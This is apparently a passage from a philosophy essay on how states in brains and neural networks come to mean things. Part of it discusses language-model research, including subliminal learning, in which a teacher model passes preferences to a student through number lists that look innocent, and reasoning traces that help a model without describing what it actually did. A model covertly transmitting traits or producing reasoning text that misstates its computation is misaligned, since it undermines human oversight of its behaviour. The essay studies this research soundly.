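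Teleosemantics narrows the choice by excluding eavesdroppers. A wolf might learn to find beavers by listening for their tail slaps, and to the wolf a splash would mean that beavers are nearby. That doesn't affect what the splash means among beavers, because the habit of slapping did not persist by helping wolves. The theory does not help choose between Nora's two mechanisms, because selection or learning gave both of them their functions.

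### A symbol that reads itself

Szangolies wanted to explain how a symbol could mean something to the system that contains it. In a 2016 Conscious Entities discussion of his theory, he took a symbol's meaning to be the action it evokes, or more exactly whatever that action is suited to. He looked to actions because he thought relations between symbols could not be enough to give them meaning. We can find the same pattern of relations in any sufficiently large collection of things, so a network of symbols could be about almost anything.

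His example was Pavlov's dogs, which salivate when they hear a bell. Saliva is useful for eating but not for dealing with a bell, so the bell stands for food. But Szangolies denied that it stands for food to the dog, which knows only that it has started to salivate. The bell means food to Pavlov, who watches the dog and knows what saliva is for. A commenter agreed that any meaning here comes from Pavlov, but traced it to his plan to make the dog salivate. On that view, the bell means salivation, and food may not be part of its meaning.

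A teleosemanticist would disagree with both of them. Saliva helps dogs digest, which is presumably why dogs can learn to salivate at signs of food. The state the bell produces in the dog therefore means that food is coming, even when Pavlov is out of the room. The dog does not need to know anything about that state, just as Nora can believe there is water in her flask without knowing anything about her neurons.

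Szangolies also wanted the symbol to be a symbol *for* the dog. If that requires a reader inside the dog's head, which philosophers call a homunculus, it leads back to the regress Ryder illustrated with the thermometer.

Szangolies illustrated the problem with a variation on John Searle's Chinese Room. In the original, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle imagines following a computer program for responding to Chinese characters slipped under the door. People outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese, although Searle understands none of it. In Szangolies's version, the man in the room learns Chinese by carrying out instructions such as drawing a circle. He may really learn the language, but only because he can already think about circles and about what his teacher wants. A theory that explained thought by putting such a man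 inside the head would therefore assume the ability it was meant to explain.

The proposed remedy comes from the study of reproduction. A machine that copies itself seems to need a complete plan of itself. Since the plan is part of the machine, it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) explains how the mathematician John von Neumann avoided this regress by giving the plan two roles. The machine sometimes follows the plan as instructions and sometimes copies it as an object, and a supervisory unit controls which it does. The plan (P) then needs to describe only the rest of the machine (M). The machine first follows P to build another M, then copies P without interpreting it, so that the new M has its own P.

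Von Neumann's machines were patterns on a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. In Szangolies's theory, pattern X means pattern Y to pattern Z if X causes Z to build Y. Z is a separate reader here, so the regress could still arise. A self-copying pattern, however, causes itself to build something, so it means that thing to itself. Szangolies connects the pattern with the world by letting the senses alter its plan. When an agent sees a flower, the plan changes, and the next pattern includes the change. This new pattern acts as signals to the body, and might make the agent say "flower".

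One commenter objected that somebody must have taught the agent to say "flower", so the word's meaning would depend on the teacher's thoughts. Szangolies replied that the teacher is just part of the environment and could be a robot without thoughts. This reply is fair because learning requires only a reliable source of feedback.

A harder objection was that if meaning is the action that something evokes, water falling on a rock seems to mean something to the rock, because it makes the rock vibrate and may even move it. Szangolies answered that the rock merely reacts. Grabbing for an apple succeeds only if there is an apple, whereas the rock's vibration has no condition for success.

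This answer excludes the rock, but it is a problem for the self-copying pattern. A pattern on a grid also just changes as the rules require. Its copying can't succeed or fail unless selection, learning or a goal sets a standard for success, and then whichever of these sets the standard explains what the pattern means. Living cells also follow their DNA and copy it, so if self-reading were enough for meaning, a bacterium would have symbols that meant something to it. However, *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* calls the match between cells and von Neumann's machine rather loose.

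Self-reading also does not explain mistakes. In a discussion hosted by FQXi, which funds physics research, Szangolies argued that his construction does what an infinite series of inner readers would do. Another participant answered that explaining errors in reference is a separate problem. If a paper flower alters the plan just as a real one would, the pattern still builds exactly what its plan specifies. Whether the agent is wrong depends on what its resulting actions are suited to, and that is again underdetermined, as Szangolies accepted. In later work he stopped relying on actions to connect the pattern with the world and relied partly on conscious experience instead.

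A simpler way to stop the regress is to deny that inner states need anyone to read them. When a beaver hears a splash, it dives without first working out what the splash means. Millikan's consumers are mechanisms that respond in this way, so none of them has to be a homunculus. The drawback is that nothing in the theory makes a symbol meaningful *to* the animal in the sense Szangolies had in mind.

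### Moving a state from one language model to another

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. As it processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can copy these activations and insert them elsewhere to see what happens when an inner state has a new reader.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a small network to convert activations from the middle of one model into the corresponding activations of another, then tested it on 20 new questions. For three pairs of models, the converted activation was closest to the second model's own activation for the same question 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

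He then inserted converted activations into the second model while it responded to the bare prompt "Answer:". The model wrote up to 25 tokens (words or parts of words), and he checked which of the 20 questions the text most resembled. He ran 30 trials for each pair of models. When the activations came from Qwen2-0.5B and went into Phi-3-mini, the text most resembled the source question in 23.3 per cent of trials. This never happened when he inserted the activations for a different question. When the second model was Mistral-7B, the rate was zero for both source models.

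Even the successful trials rarely produced an answer to the question. A state from "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and a state from a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that he transferred a vehicle but not its meaning.

An action-based theorist would probably agree, since the state no longer had the effects that made it a state about the square of 9. But the positive result comes from only seven trials, and the conversion was far from perfect. Phi-3-mini may have received a damaged copy of the state, so the experiment may not show how a new reader would use an intact one. With Mistral-7B, a researcher could match the converted state to its question about half the time, yet inserting it did not move the model's text towards that question. An observer can therefore get information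 from a state that has no such effect on the system containing it.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only if the teacher and the student were made from the same base model.

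People see nothing about cats in these lists of numbers, though the lists may contain faint hints, such as extra nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. They used the same noisy network as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken an effect that depends on sensible associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in the model Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They infer that the preference travels largely through accidental links between animals and numbers, and argue that a teacher and student must start with the same weights to share these links.

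Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared starting weights help subliminal learning a great deal but are not necessary for it. They mostly used much smaller models, and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
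|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These random lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia family of models but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo family, so the order and context of the numbers seem to matter more in the OLMo models.

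Researchers also disagree about the method of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect grew and then shrank as the addition got larger, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With one size of addition, students of a teacher model with a bias towards wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without one.

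Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it cannot be only an artifact of LoRA. But some of their strongest results between different models came after so much training that the students had become worse at predicting text. The effect seems possible under more conditions than Cloud and colleagues thought, but weak or fragile under many of them.

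It is also unclear how much of a teacher's preference the student picks up. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, told some teachers to love cats and others to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42 per cent of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. In this case the students picked up the topic from the numbers, but not the attitude. The attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65 per cent of answers if their teacher loved it and 3 per cent if their teacher hated it.

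If every effect counted as meaning, the lists would mean something about cats to a student that shares the teacher's weights, and little or nothing to most other readers. But the lists seem to change the student much as the water changes the rock, since the student does not use them as a guide to anything about cats. Training favours whatever helps the student predict the numbers, and the new preference is a by-product. A teleosemanticist can therefore deny that the lists are about cats. The answer might be different if someone kept sending out such lists because the lists spread a preference.

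### Reasoning text and its ordinary meaning

Language models often write out reasoning before they answer, and this tends to improve the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the text helps because it describes the right steps. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using 500,000 examples that each contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and a correct path. They then made a second training set by swapping the records between mazes, so that each record described the exploration of a different maze.

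On new mazes of the same type, a model trained without records found a correct path 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent for a model trained on the proper records and 83.3 per cent for a model trained on the swapped records. The model trained on swapped records wrote out a record before each answer, but even when its path was correct, the record was never a valid search of the maze. On cave-like mazes, a kind absent from both models' training, the model trained on swapped records solved 11.7 per cent and the model trained on proper records solved none.

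A line in one of these records looks like a report that the search visited a certain cell, but it evidently did not have to serve as one for the model. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, performance first fell and then recovered as the proportion of swapped records rose. This suggests that the records helped by being consistent rather than by being correct.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes thinking of a language model's reasoning text as stored results. The model produces one token at a time, and whatever it carries over to the next step has to be recoverable from the text so far. The paper illustrates this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), each of which can be calculated from the earlier ones. A program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, as long as it subtracted ten from every number it read and added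 ten to every number it wrote. A person would take "24" to mean twenty-four, but the program uses it as fourteen.

This is another harmless difference of convention, because how the program calculates with "24" shows which number it stands for. The swapped maze records are harder to interpret. They could be in a private code that nobody has worked out, or writing them might help for a reason unrelated to what they represent, such as giving the network more steps in which to compute. On an action-based account, they are about the maze only if the model uses differences between them to deal with differences between mazes.

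Reasoning text may sometimes mean what it appears to mean. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they adapted a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, but the task was still a maze. Levy and colleagues suggest that long training on human writing may incline models to use words in roughly their usual sense. Whether a particular model does so depends on how it uses the words, and its success does not show how it uses them.

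### Readers that change over time

A reader can also differ from its own earlier self. Levy and colleagues compare a language model to someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. Any private code will work, because the person decodes it the same way after each reset. But the code would fail if the reader changed. If someone replaced the Catalan program halfway through with one that did not subtract ten, the new program would read "24" as twenty-four and get the wrong answer.

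The same symbols can also affect a language model differently as it trains. Tang and colleagues made teachers from a version of Pythia-160M that had completed 85,000 training steps. The lists of numbers these teachers produced had more effect on later versions of the model than on the 85,000-step version itself.

Suppose Nora writes "fill the flask at the usual place" in her notebook. When she reads the note a year later, she has switched to a different spring and forgotten the old one, so she goes to the new one. A stored memory could mislead her in the same way, since what she does with it depends on what else she has learned since.

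A thinker's surroundings can also change without her noticing. Tyler Burge described the best-known example, slow switching, in 1988. Suppose someone secretly moves Nora to Twin Earth, where the rivers contain XYZ. On her first day there, her thought that a river contains water is still about H2O, and is false. After she has spent years drinking from the rivers and talking to the locals, it seems to be about XYZ, and true. Paul Boghossian pointed out that this could make her reasoning invalid. She remembers swimming in water as a child, believes that there is water in her flask, and concludes that she once swam in the kind of liquid in her flask. If her memory is about H2O and her belief is about XYZ, the conclusion does not follow, and she cannot discover the mistake by reflection.

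In the brain, the neural activity that carries a representation may change while the surroundings and the behaviour stay the same. Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported in 2017 that when mice ran through a familiar virtual maze, many cells in the parietal cortex changed what they responded to over days and weeks, although the mice performed the task as well as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. For example, a cell might fire before left turns one week and before right turns a month later.

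Whether the meaning has changed in these cases depends on what we think fixes it.

| | Present use | Past function | Inferential role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's note after a year | Changed | Unchanged | Changed, if her beliefs about the place count |
| "Water" after years on Twin Earth | Perhaps unchanged, as either liquid serves her purposes | Changes gradually | Unchanged inside her head, changed if the role extends to the rivers |
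| Firing of the drifting cell | Changed | Depends on what has the function | Changed, as other cells take over the old role |

Defining meaning by present use gives the most natural answer for the drifting cell. If the circuits that steer the mouse have adjusted, the cell's firing now goes with right turns, and there is no reason to say that it still means "left". But the same definition makes it hard to say that Nora has misread her note. If the note means whatever her present response to it is suited to, it now means the new spring, and she has read it correctly.

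An account based on past function can say that she misread the note, because she wrote it to get her later self to the old spring. It can also explain why "water" comes to be about XYZ, as her dealings with XYZ gradually become the history that explains how she uses the word. The change would have no definite date, and a theorist who counts only recent history would put it earlier. The drifting cell is harder for this account to explain. If the cell's firing acquired the function of indicating left turns, a mouse that correctly turns right would be relying on a false signal. A teleosemanticist can answer, as Millikan does about the chameleon's new colours, that the function belongs to the mechanism that produces the signals. That function is to give the steering circuits signals they can use, and the cell's new firing still does this. But to work out what the new firing means, we would have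 to look at how the steering circuits respond to it now.

For an inferential role theorist, the mouse can still have the same thought about a left turn after the drift, because a new group of cells now plays the role the old group did. Nora's note is harder for the theory to explain. If holism is true, her concepts change whenever she learns something, so no note or memory could ever mean quite what it did when she stored it.

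The note and the drifting cell seem to need different answers because only the note carries a message across time. The earlier Nora is the sender and the later Nora is the receiver, so the later Nora can misread it. The steering circuits receive a new signal for each turn, and the cell's signals from last month are not messages for them to use now.

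## Testing what a state inside a brain or network represents by its effects

Researchers can test the idea that meaning depends on use by changing a state inside a system and seeing whether the system then behaves as it would if the world were different. Nobody can change Nora's belief about the flask without changing anything else, but researchers can do something close to this with some animals. They can do it much more precisely with artificial neural networks, where they can read and overwrite every number.

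### Information and use

Scientists may mean different things when they say that a state represents something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties. A state carries information about a feature of the world if the two are statistically related. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals, and it is in a usable format if the rest of the system could extract it. The system uses the state if the state affects later processing.

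When a rat looks for food in a maze, one of its brain states may vary with the texture of the walls. That information doesn't help it find the food, though it would become useful if the rat tried to climb out. The signals leaving its eyes contain useful information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple mechanism could extract it. Researchers often count information as usable if it is linearly decodable, meaning roughly that a weighted sum of the activity can recover it. But it's possible that nothing in the rat's brain responds to the information, even if it is linearly decodable.

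The information a state carries is not enough to identify an error. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that she reaches to the left for an object on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. But her visual states still vary reliably with the positions of objects, only in reverse, and an observer who knew about the glasses could work out from her brain where the object was. To find the mistake, we have to look at what the state leads her to do. She reaches for the place where an object causing that state would be if she weren't wearing the glasses. One could also say that the state is fine and that she misuses it, but the error would still depend on the connection between the state and the reach.

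Neuroscientists sometimes apply a stricter standard, which Baker and colleagues trace to Parker and Newsome. They call neural activity a perceptual representation only if changing it changes the subject's judgements and preventing it impairs perception. In one well-known case, a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of its nervous system may carry information about the dots, but intervening on an area called MT changed the monkey's decisions. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, makes people see something face-like, and damage there impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

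This standard excludes some states that may well represent something. Someone might memorise a foreign phrase by its sound, and the memory might not affect how they respond to speakers of the language until they have learned more of it. An action-based theorist can appeal to what the memory would do later, but an experiment on the person's present behaviour will miss that later effect. Experiments also tend to test for less than the theory requires. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers reported that they think of representations in terms of their effects but publish work that tests only whether information is usable, and nobody reported the reverse.

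### Reading a state and changing it

In a neural network, the test usually starts with a probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict some fact from the network's activations. They then change the activations until the probe's prediction changes, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the network's output fits the new prediction.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, discuss an early example, a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. The correlation alone would not have shown that the neuron affected what the network wrote, because activations have so many dimensions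 that some weighted sum of them is likely to match some simple fact about the world, even if the later layers never use it.

A high probe score may not even show that the network worked anything out, because the fact may be obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input predicts the fact, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole input could predict it. The network's share of the available range is

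(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's tests, a change in the data lowered the network's score from 0.64 to 0.40. The change also raised the floor from 0.01 to 0.09 and lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. As a share of the range between floor and ceiling, the network's score was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it. The score fell because the data contained less for the network to recover, not because the network failed on unfamiliar material, and it still recovered about the same proportion.

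### A game board inside a network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games could not explain this, because another network, trained without any games that began with a particular opening move, did almost as well on those games.

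Li and colleagues then trained a probe to read whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer it was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for a network with random weights. They altered the activations so that the probe's output changed for one square, and counted the mismatches between the moves the network predicted and the legal moves on the altered board. The average fell from 2.68 mismatches without the alteration to 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

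The probe was itself a small nonlinear network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that it might have computed the board from information about past moves. Linear probes, which are too simple to do much computing, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This raised accuracy to 99.6 per cent, against 75 per cent for colours. They could also flip a disc by adding a vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 mismatches.

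Garg later found that a record of where the players had placed discs was enough to explain the linear probe's score for colours, but not its score for ownership. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert ownership into colour, so the two descriptions contain the same information, but only ownership was in a format that a linear probe could read.

Other experiments suggest that the result does not depend on one particular network. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the board even in single-layer networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several families of larger models without using labelled boards, and they identified board positions with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

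But the network does not always seem to need its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, increasingly often as the game went on. When few squares are empty, simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet altering the represented board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with only 0.112 mismatches on average. So a state may be able to control the output even when the network could have reached the same output without it. Parker and Newsome's other requirement, that preventing the activity should impair performance, would better test whether the network was relying on the represented board.

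The training data matter as well. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network trained on championship games instead of random ones might predict a move after one sequence of play but reject it after another that led to the same board. If its predictions depended only on a representation of the board, the sequence should not have mattered. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move breaks, but they have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

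Altering activations can also put a network into a state that it would never enter on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this happens often with a wide range of methods. It can be harmless if later layers process the unusual state much like a normal one. But it can also activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and the output may then change as the researchers predicted but for the wrong reason.

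This worry applies to the Othello results on impossible boards. Li and colleagues also had to repeat each change from layer to layer because later layers partly undid it. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an abnormal pathway produced almost exactly the legal moves for a thousand different boards, and if two quite different ways of altering the activations had nearly the same effect. Researchers can reduce the risk by copying in a state that the network produced for some other input, although even that state may not normally occur alongside the network's other activations.

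### A state that is readable but has little effect

In a more recent case, probing and intervention gave different answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is, and is close to zero when one token is almost certain:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, was easy to read from its activations. When they grouped the activations by entropy and averaged each group, the averages formed an orderly curve. They then pushed the activations towards 20 points along this curve, corresponding to entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats (a unit of information). If the model used this state to set its uncertainty, the entropy of its predictions should have changed by about as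 much. It changed by only 0.04 nats when the model was answering a chat prompt and 0.06 nats when it was reading web text.

The same model also represented surprise, meaning how improbable it had predicted the latest token to be. Pushing the activations towards higher surprise made the model less certain about the next token, and pushing them the other way made it more certain. Over a comparable range, this changed the entropy of its next-token prediction by roughly the full amount.

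Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model's uncertainty depends substantially on its representation of surprise but not on its representation of entropy. The difference in effect is large, but they pushed the activations along the entropy curve in layers 4 to 20 and along the surprise curve in layers 0 to 39, out of 80 layers. The experiment therefore counts only against the model using the entropy state in layers 4 to 20 to set the entropy of its next prediction. The state might do more in later layers or affect something else. Similarly, the actions a language model chooses can fail to match the beliefs that researchers decode from it.

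### Matching a network to an algorithm

The experiments so far changed one kind of state at a time. Causal abstraction is a way to test a claim about a whole algorithm. Researchers write down the steps they think a network follows and match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network. Changing that part should then have the same result as changing the variable:

translation of (the network after a change) = the algorithm after the matching change

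*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces. She should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches.

A small circuit can do this. Inputs A1 and A2 stand for the shapes, and A3 and A4 for the expressions on the faces. B1 is 1 if the shapes are the same and 0 if they differ, and B2 is set the same way for the expressions. The output C is 1, meaning "yes", if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.

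Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for saying that a state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. B2 carries information about whether the faces match, and C depends on B2. B2 could also misrepresent the faces, for example if both were smiling but a researcher forced B2 to 0.

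| | B1 | B2 | C | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes match, circuit runs normally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapes match, B2 forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapes differ, circuit runs normally | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapes differ, B2 forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, the circuit gives the answer that would have been right if the faces had differed, so it makes sense to say that B2 represents the faces as different when they are the same. This assumes that A3 and A4 already stand for faces. If they stood for two lamps, the same B2 would stand for whether the lamps were in the same state (both on or both off). We can use causal abstraction to work out what the middle of a system represents once we know what its inputs and outputs represent, but it does not explain why those represent what they do.

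Geiger and colleagues report that a neural network trained on this kind of task does implement the circuit, but no group of neurons corresponded to B1 or B2. They found the variables only by rotating the space of activations, which means looking at weighted combinations of neurons.

If researchers may recombine neurons, they need to decide how much recombination to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit that computes the final answer in a single step from all four inputs. It also computes whether the shapes match but doesn't use the result, and it has no variable for whether the faces match. An observer can still infer that the faces match when the shapes match and the answer is "yes". With a suitable translation, this circuit counts as an implementation of the original one. But to imitate forcing B1 to 0, a researcher has to replace the rule that produces the answer, which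 seems more like building a different circuit than changing a state of this one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. Finding a match therefore means little unless researchers restrict the translation. Researchers usually allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit.

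Geiger and colleagues answer that a good match should help to predict what a system will do in new cases. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A contrived translation that fits her answers about shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. This is a good reply because it exposes the match to a test it could fail. New cases can exclude translations that merely repeat what the researchers already knew, although, as Kripke's sceptic would point out, no finite number of them will exclude every rival algorithm.

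### From effects to contents

Even a well-supported match between an algorithm and a network can leave open what a state represents. Suppose a network does the matching task correctly except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. According to the original circuit, the network misrepresents that pair. But an algorithm whose variable stands for "the same, or this particular pair" would fit the network perfectly, and according to that algorithm the network makes no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. Further interventions will not solve it, because the disjunctive algorithm predicts their results at least as well as the original circuit does.

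Geiger and colleagues suggest that the original circuit may still be the better explanation because it is simpler, or because the larger system tends to correct the odd response as an error. Error correction seems the more promising basis for content, since simplicity may reflect only what researchers find convenient, as Egan would say. A teleosemanticist would also look for something like error correction.

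The frog raises the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues point out that scientists have known for decades which part of its brain helps produce the strike, but that this has not settled the dispute about what the state means. They add that a stroke might also change how the frog hunts, but not because of anything the damaged cells represented. An experimenter could rule out such an effect by stimulating only the relevant cells and making the frog strike at nothing. The frog would then be acting as if there were food in front of it, but equally as if there were something small and dark moving there.

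Interventions can rule out some candidates for what a state represents. In the Othello network, they favour the discs on the board over the moves that players have made, provided that the altered states were not too unnatural to be informative. When the states were altered to match boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, the network's predictions fitted those boards.

The language model's representation of surprise is harder to interpret. Judged by its causes, it means that the latest token was improbable, but judged by its effects, it might mean that the next token will be hard to predict, because that is when the model should be uncertain. Both may usually be true at once, but suppose a text about cooking suddenly mentions "Hong". The word is surprising, yet "Kong" is almost certain to follow. The state is then correct if it means that the latest token was improbable, but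 wrong if it means that the next one will be hard to predict. Steering shows that the state makes the model less certain, which is compatible with both interpretations.

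## Whether language models act as if they had beliefs

Changing a state inside a network tests only a few of the state's effects at a time, but a belief is supposed to have many. If Nora believes there is water in her flask, she will say so when Ben asks, walk past the stream without stopping, and accept a bet that the flask isn't empty. Action-based accounts therefore predict that a believer's answers and choices will be consistent with each other. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this prediction in language models, and their results at first seem to disagree.

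### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the interpretationist idea that an agent has the beliefs that best predict its behaviour. They describe a case to a model and ask 16 questions about it. They infer a number, z, between 0 and 1 from some of the responses, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and use it to predict the remaining responses.

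They took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and has to judge which of two groups of participants will score higher on average.

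Three of the 16 questions ask how likely the unknown fact is, and 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision. For example, one asks only whether to screen the patient. The other 12 cover four standards, each expressed in three ways. The model might read that it should screen anyone whose chance of disease is at least 20 per cent, or that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. It might also be offered a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Anyone who wants the best expected result should give the same answer in all three cases.

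For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where β > 0

The logit of a probability *p* is ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], the logarithm of the odds. The constants α and β can differ between questions. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β determines how sharply its answers change around that point. For example, if β is 1 and α is 1.39, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no about screening when z is 0.2, and answers yes 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. If β were 3 and α were changed to keep that point at 0.2, the model would answer yes more than 98 per cent of the time when z is 0.5.

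The equation is deliberately simple, because without some restriction the test would prove nothing. A single number can encode any behaviour. For example, the first 13 digits of z could record the 13 decisions, and a flexible enough rule could read them back. In Smolin and Wilder's equation, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely, so the equation could not fit a model that screened patients at 10 and 60 per cent but not at 30.

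In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume that how much an agent values an action depends only on the action and the state of the world, not on the prompt. Without this restriction, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wants to do exactly what it does in response to each prompt, which is one of the absurd interpretations that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

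Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the three judgements of likelihood, and the judgements from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions were good. They put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, with 0.5 expected by chance) and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses (R-squared). Less capable models scored much lower, and their choices followed z only weakly and noisily. Allowing a more flexible curve or a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

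Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting responses to kinds of question they had not used to fit the equation. They fitted it to two of the three ways of expressing a standard and tested it on the third, fitted it to two domains and tested it on the other, and combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions still put cases in almost perfect order and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Predictions for the weaker models lost much more accuracy. This is better evidence of belief than the first result, because Smolin and Wilder could no longer give the equation separate constants for each question. They had to calculate from the instruction itself how likely the disease must be before the model says yes.

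### Whether the number is a belief

As with Molly and her umbrella, the decisions alone can't show whether the model gives the patient a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of disease, because lowering every α can offset higher odds behind every z. Smolin and Wilder resolve this by assuming that the probabilities a model reports equal z on average. This remains an assumption about what the reports mean, but it is reasonable for the strongest models. Measured on this scale, their decisions nearly matched the standards in their instructions, and their reported probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power above chance that all the other responses gave together.

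A sceptic could also say that the responses agree only because the same prompt caused them all. Sixteen unconnected programs that each looked up a patient's age would give well-coordinated answers about kidney disease, even though no belief connected them.

One of Smolin and Wilder's further experiments helps answer this. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then used responses that followed one piece of reasoning to predict other responses. The predictions were generally better when both sets of responses followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different ones. Since the case was the same throughout, the patient's age could not explain the difference. Something in the reasoning must have affected many responses at once, which is what an action-based theorist expects a belief to do. A theorist who thinks belief requires conscious experience could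 accept this and still deny that the models believe anything. The result also raises the question of whether a belief belongs to a model or to one run of it.

### The belief-action gap

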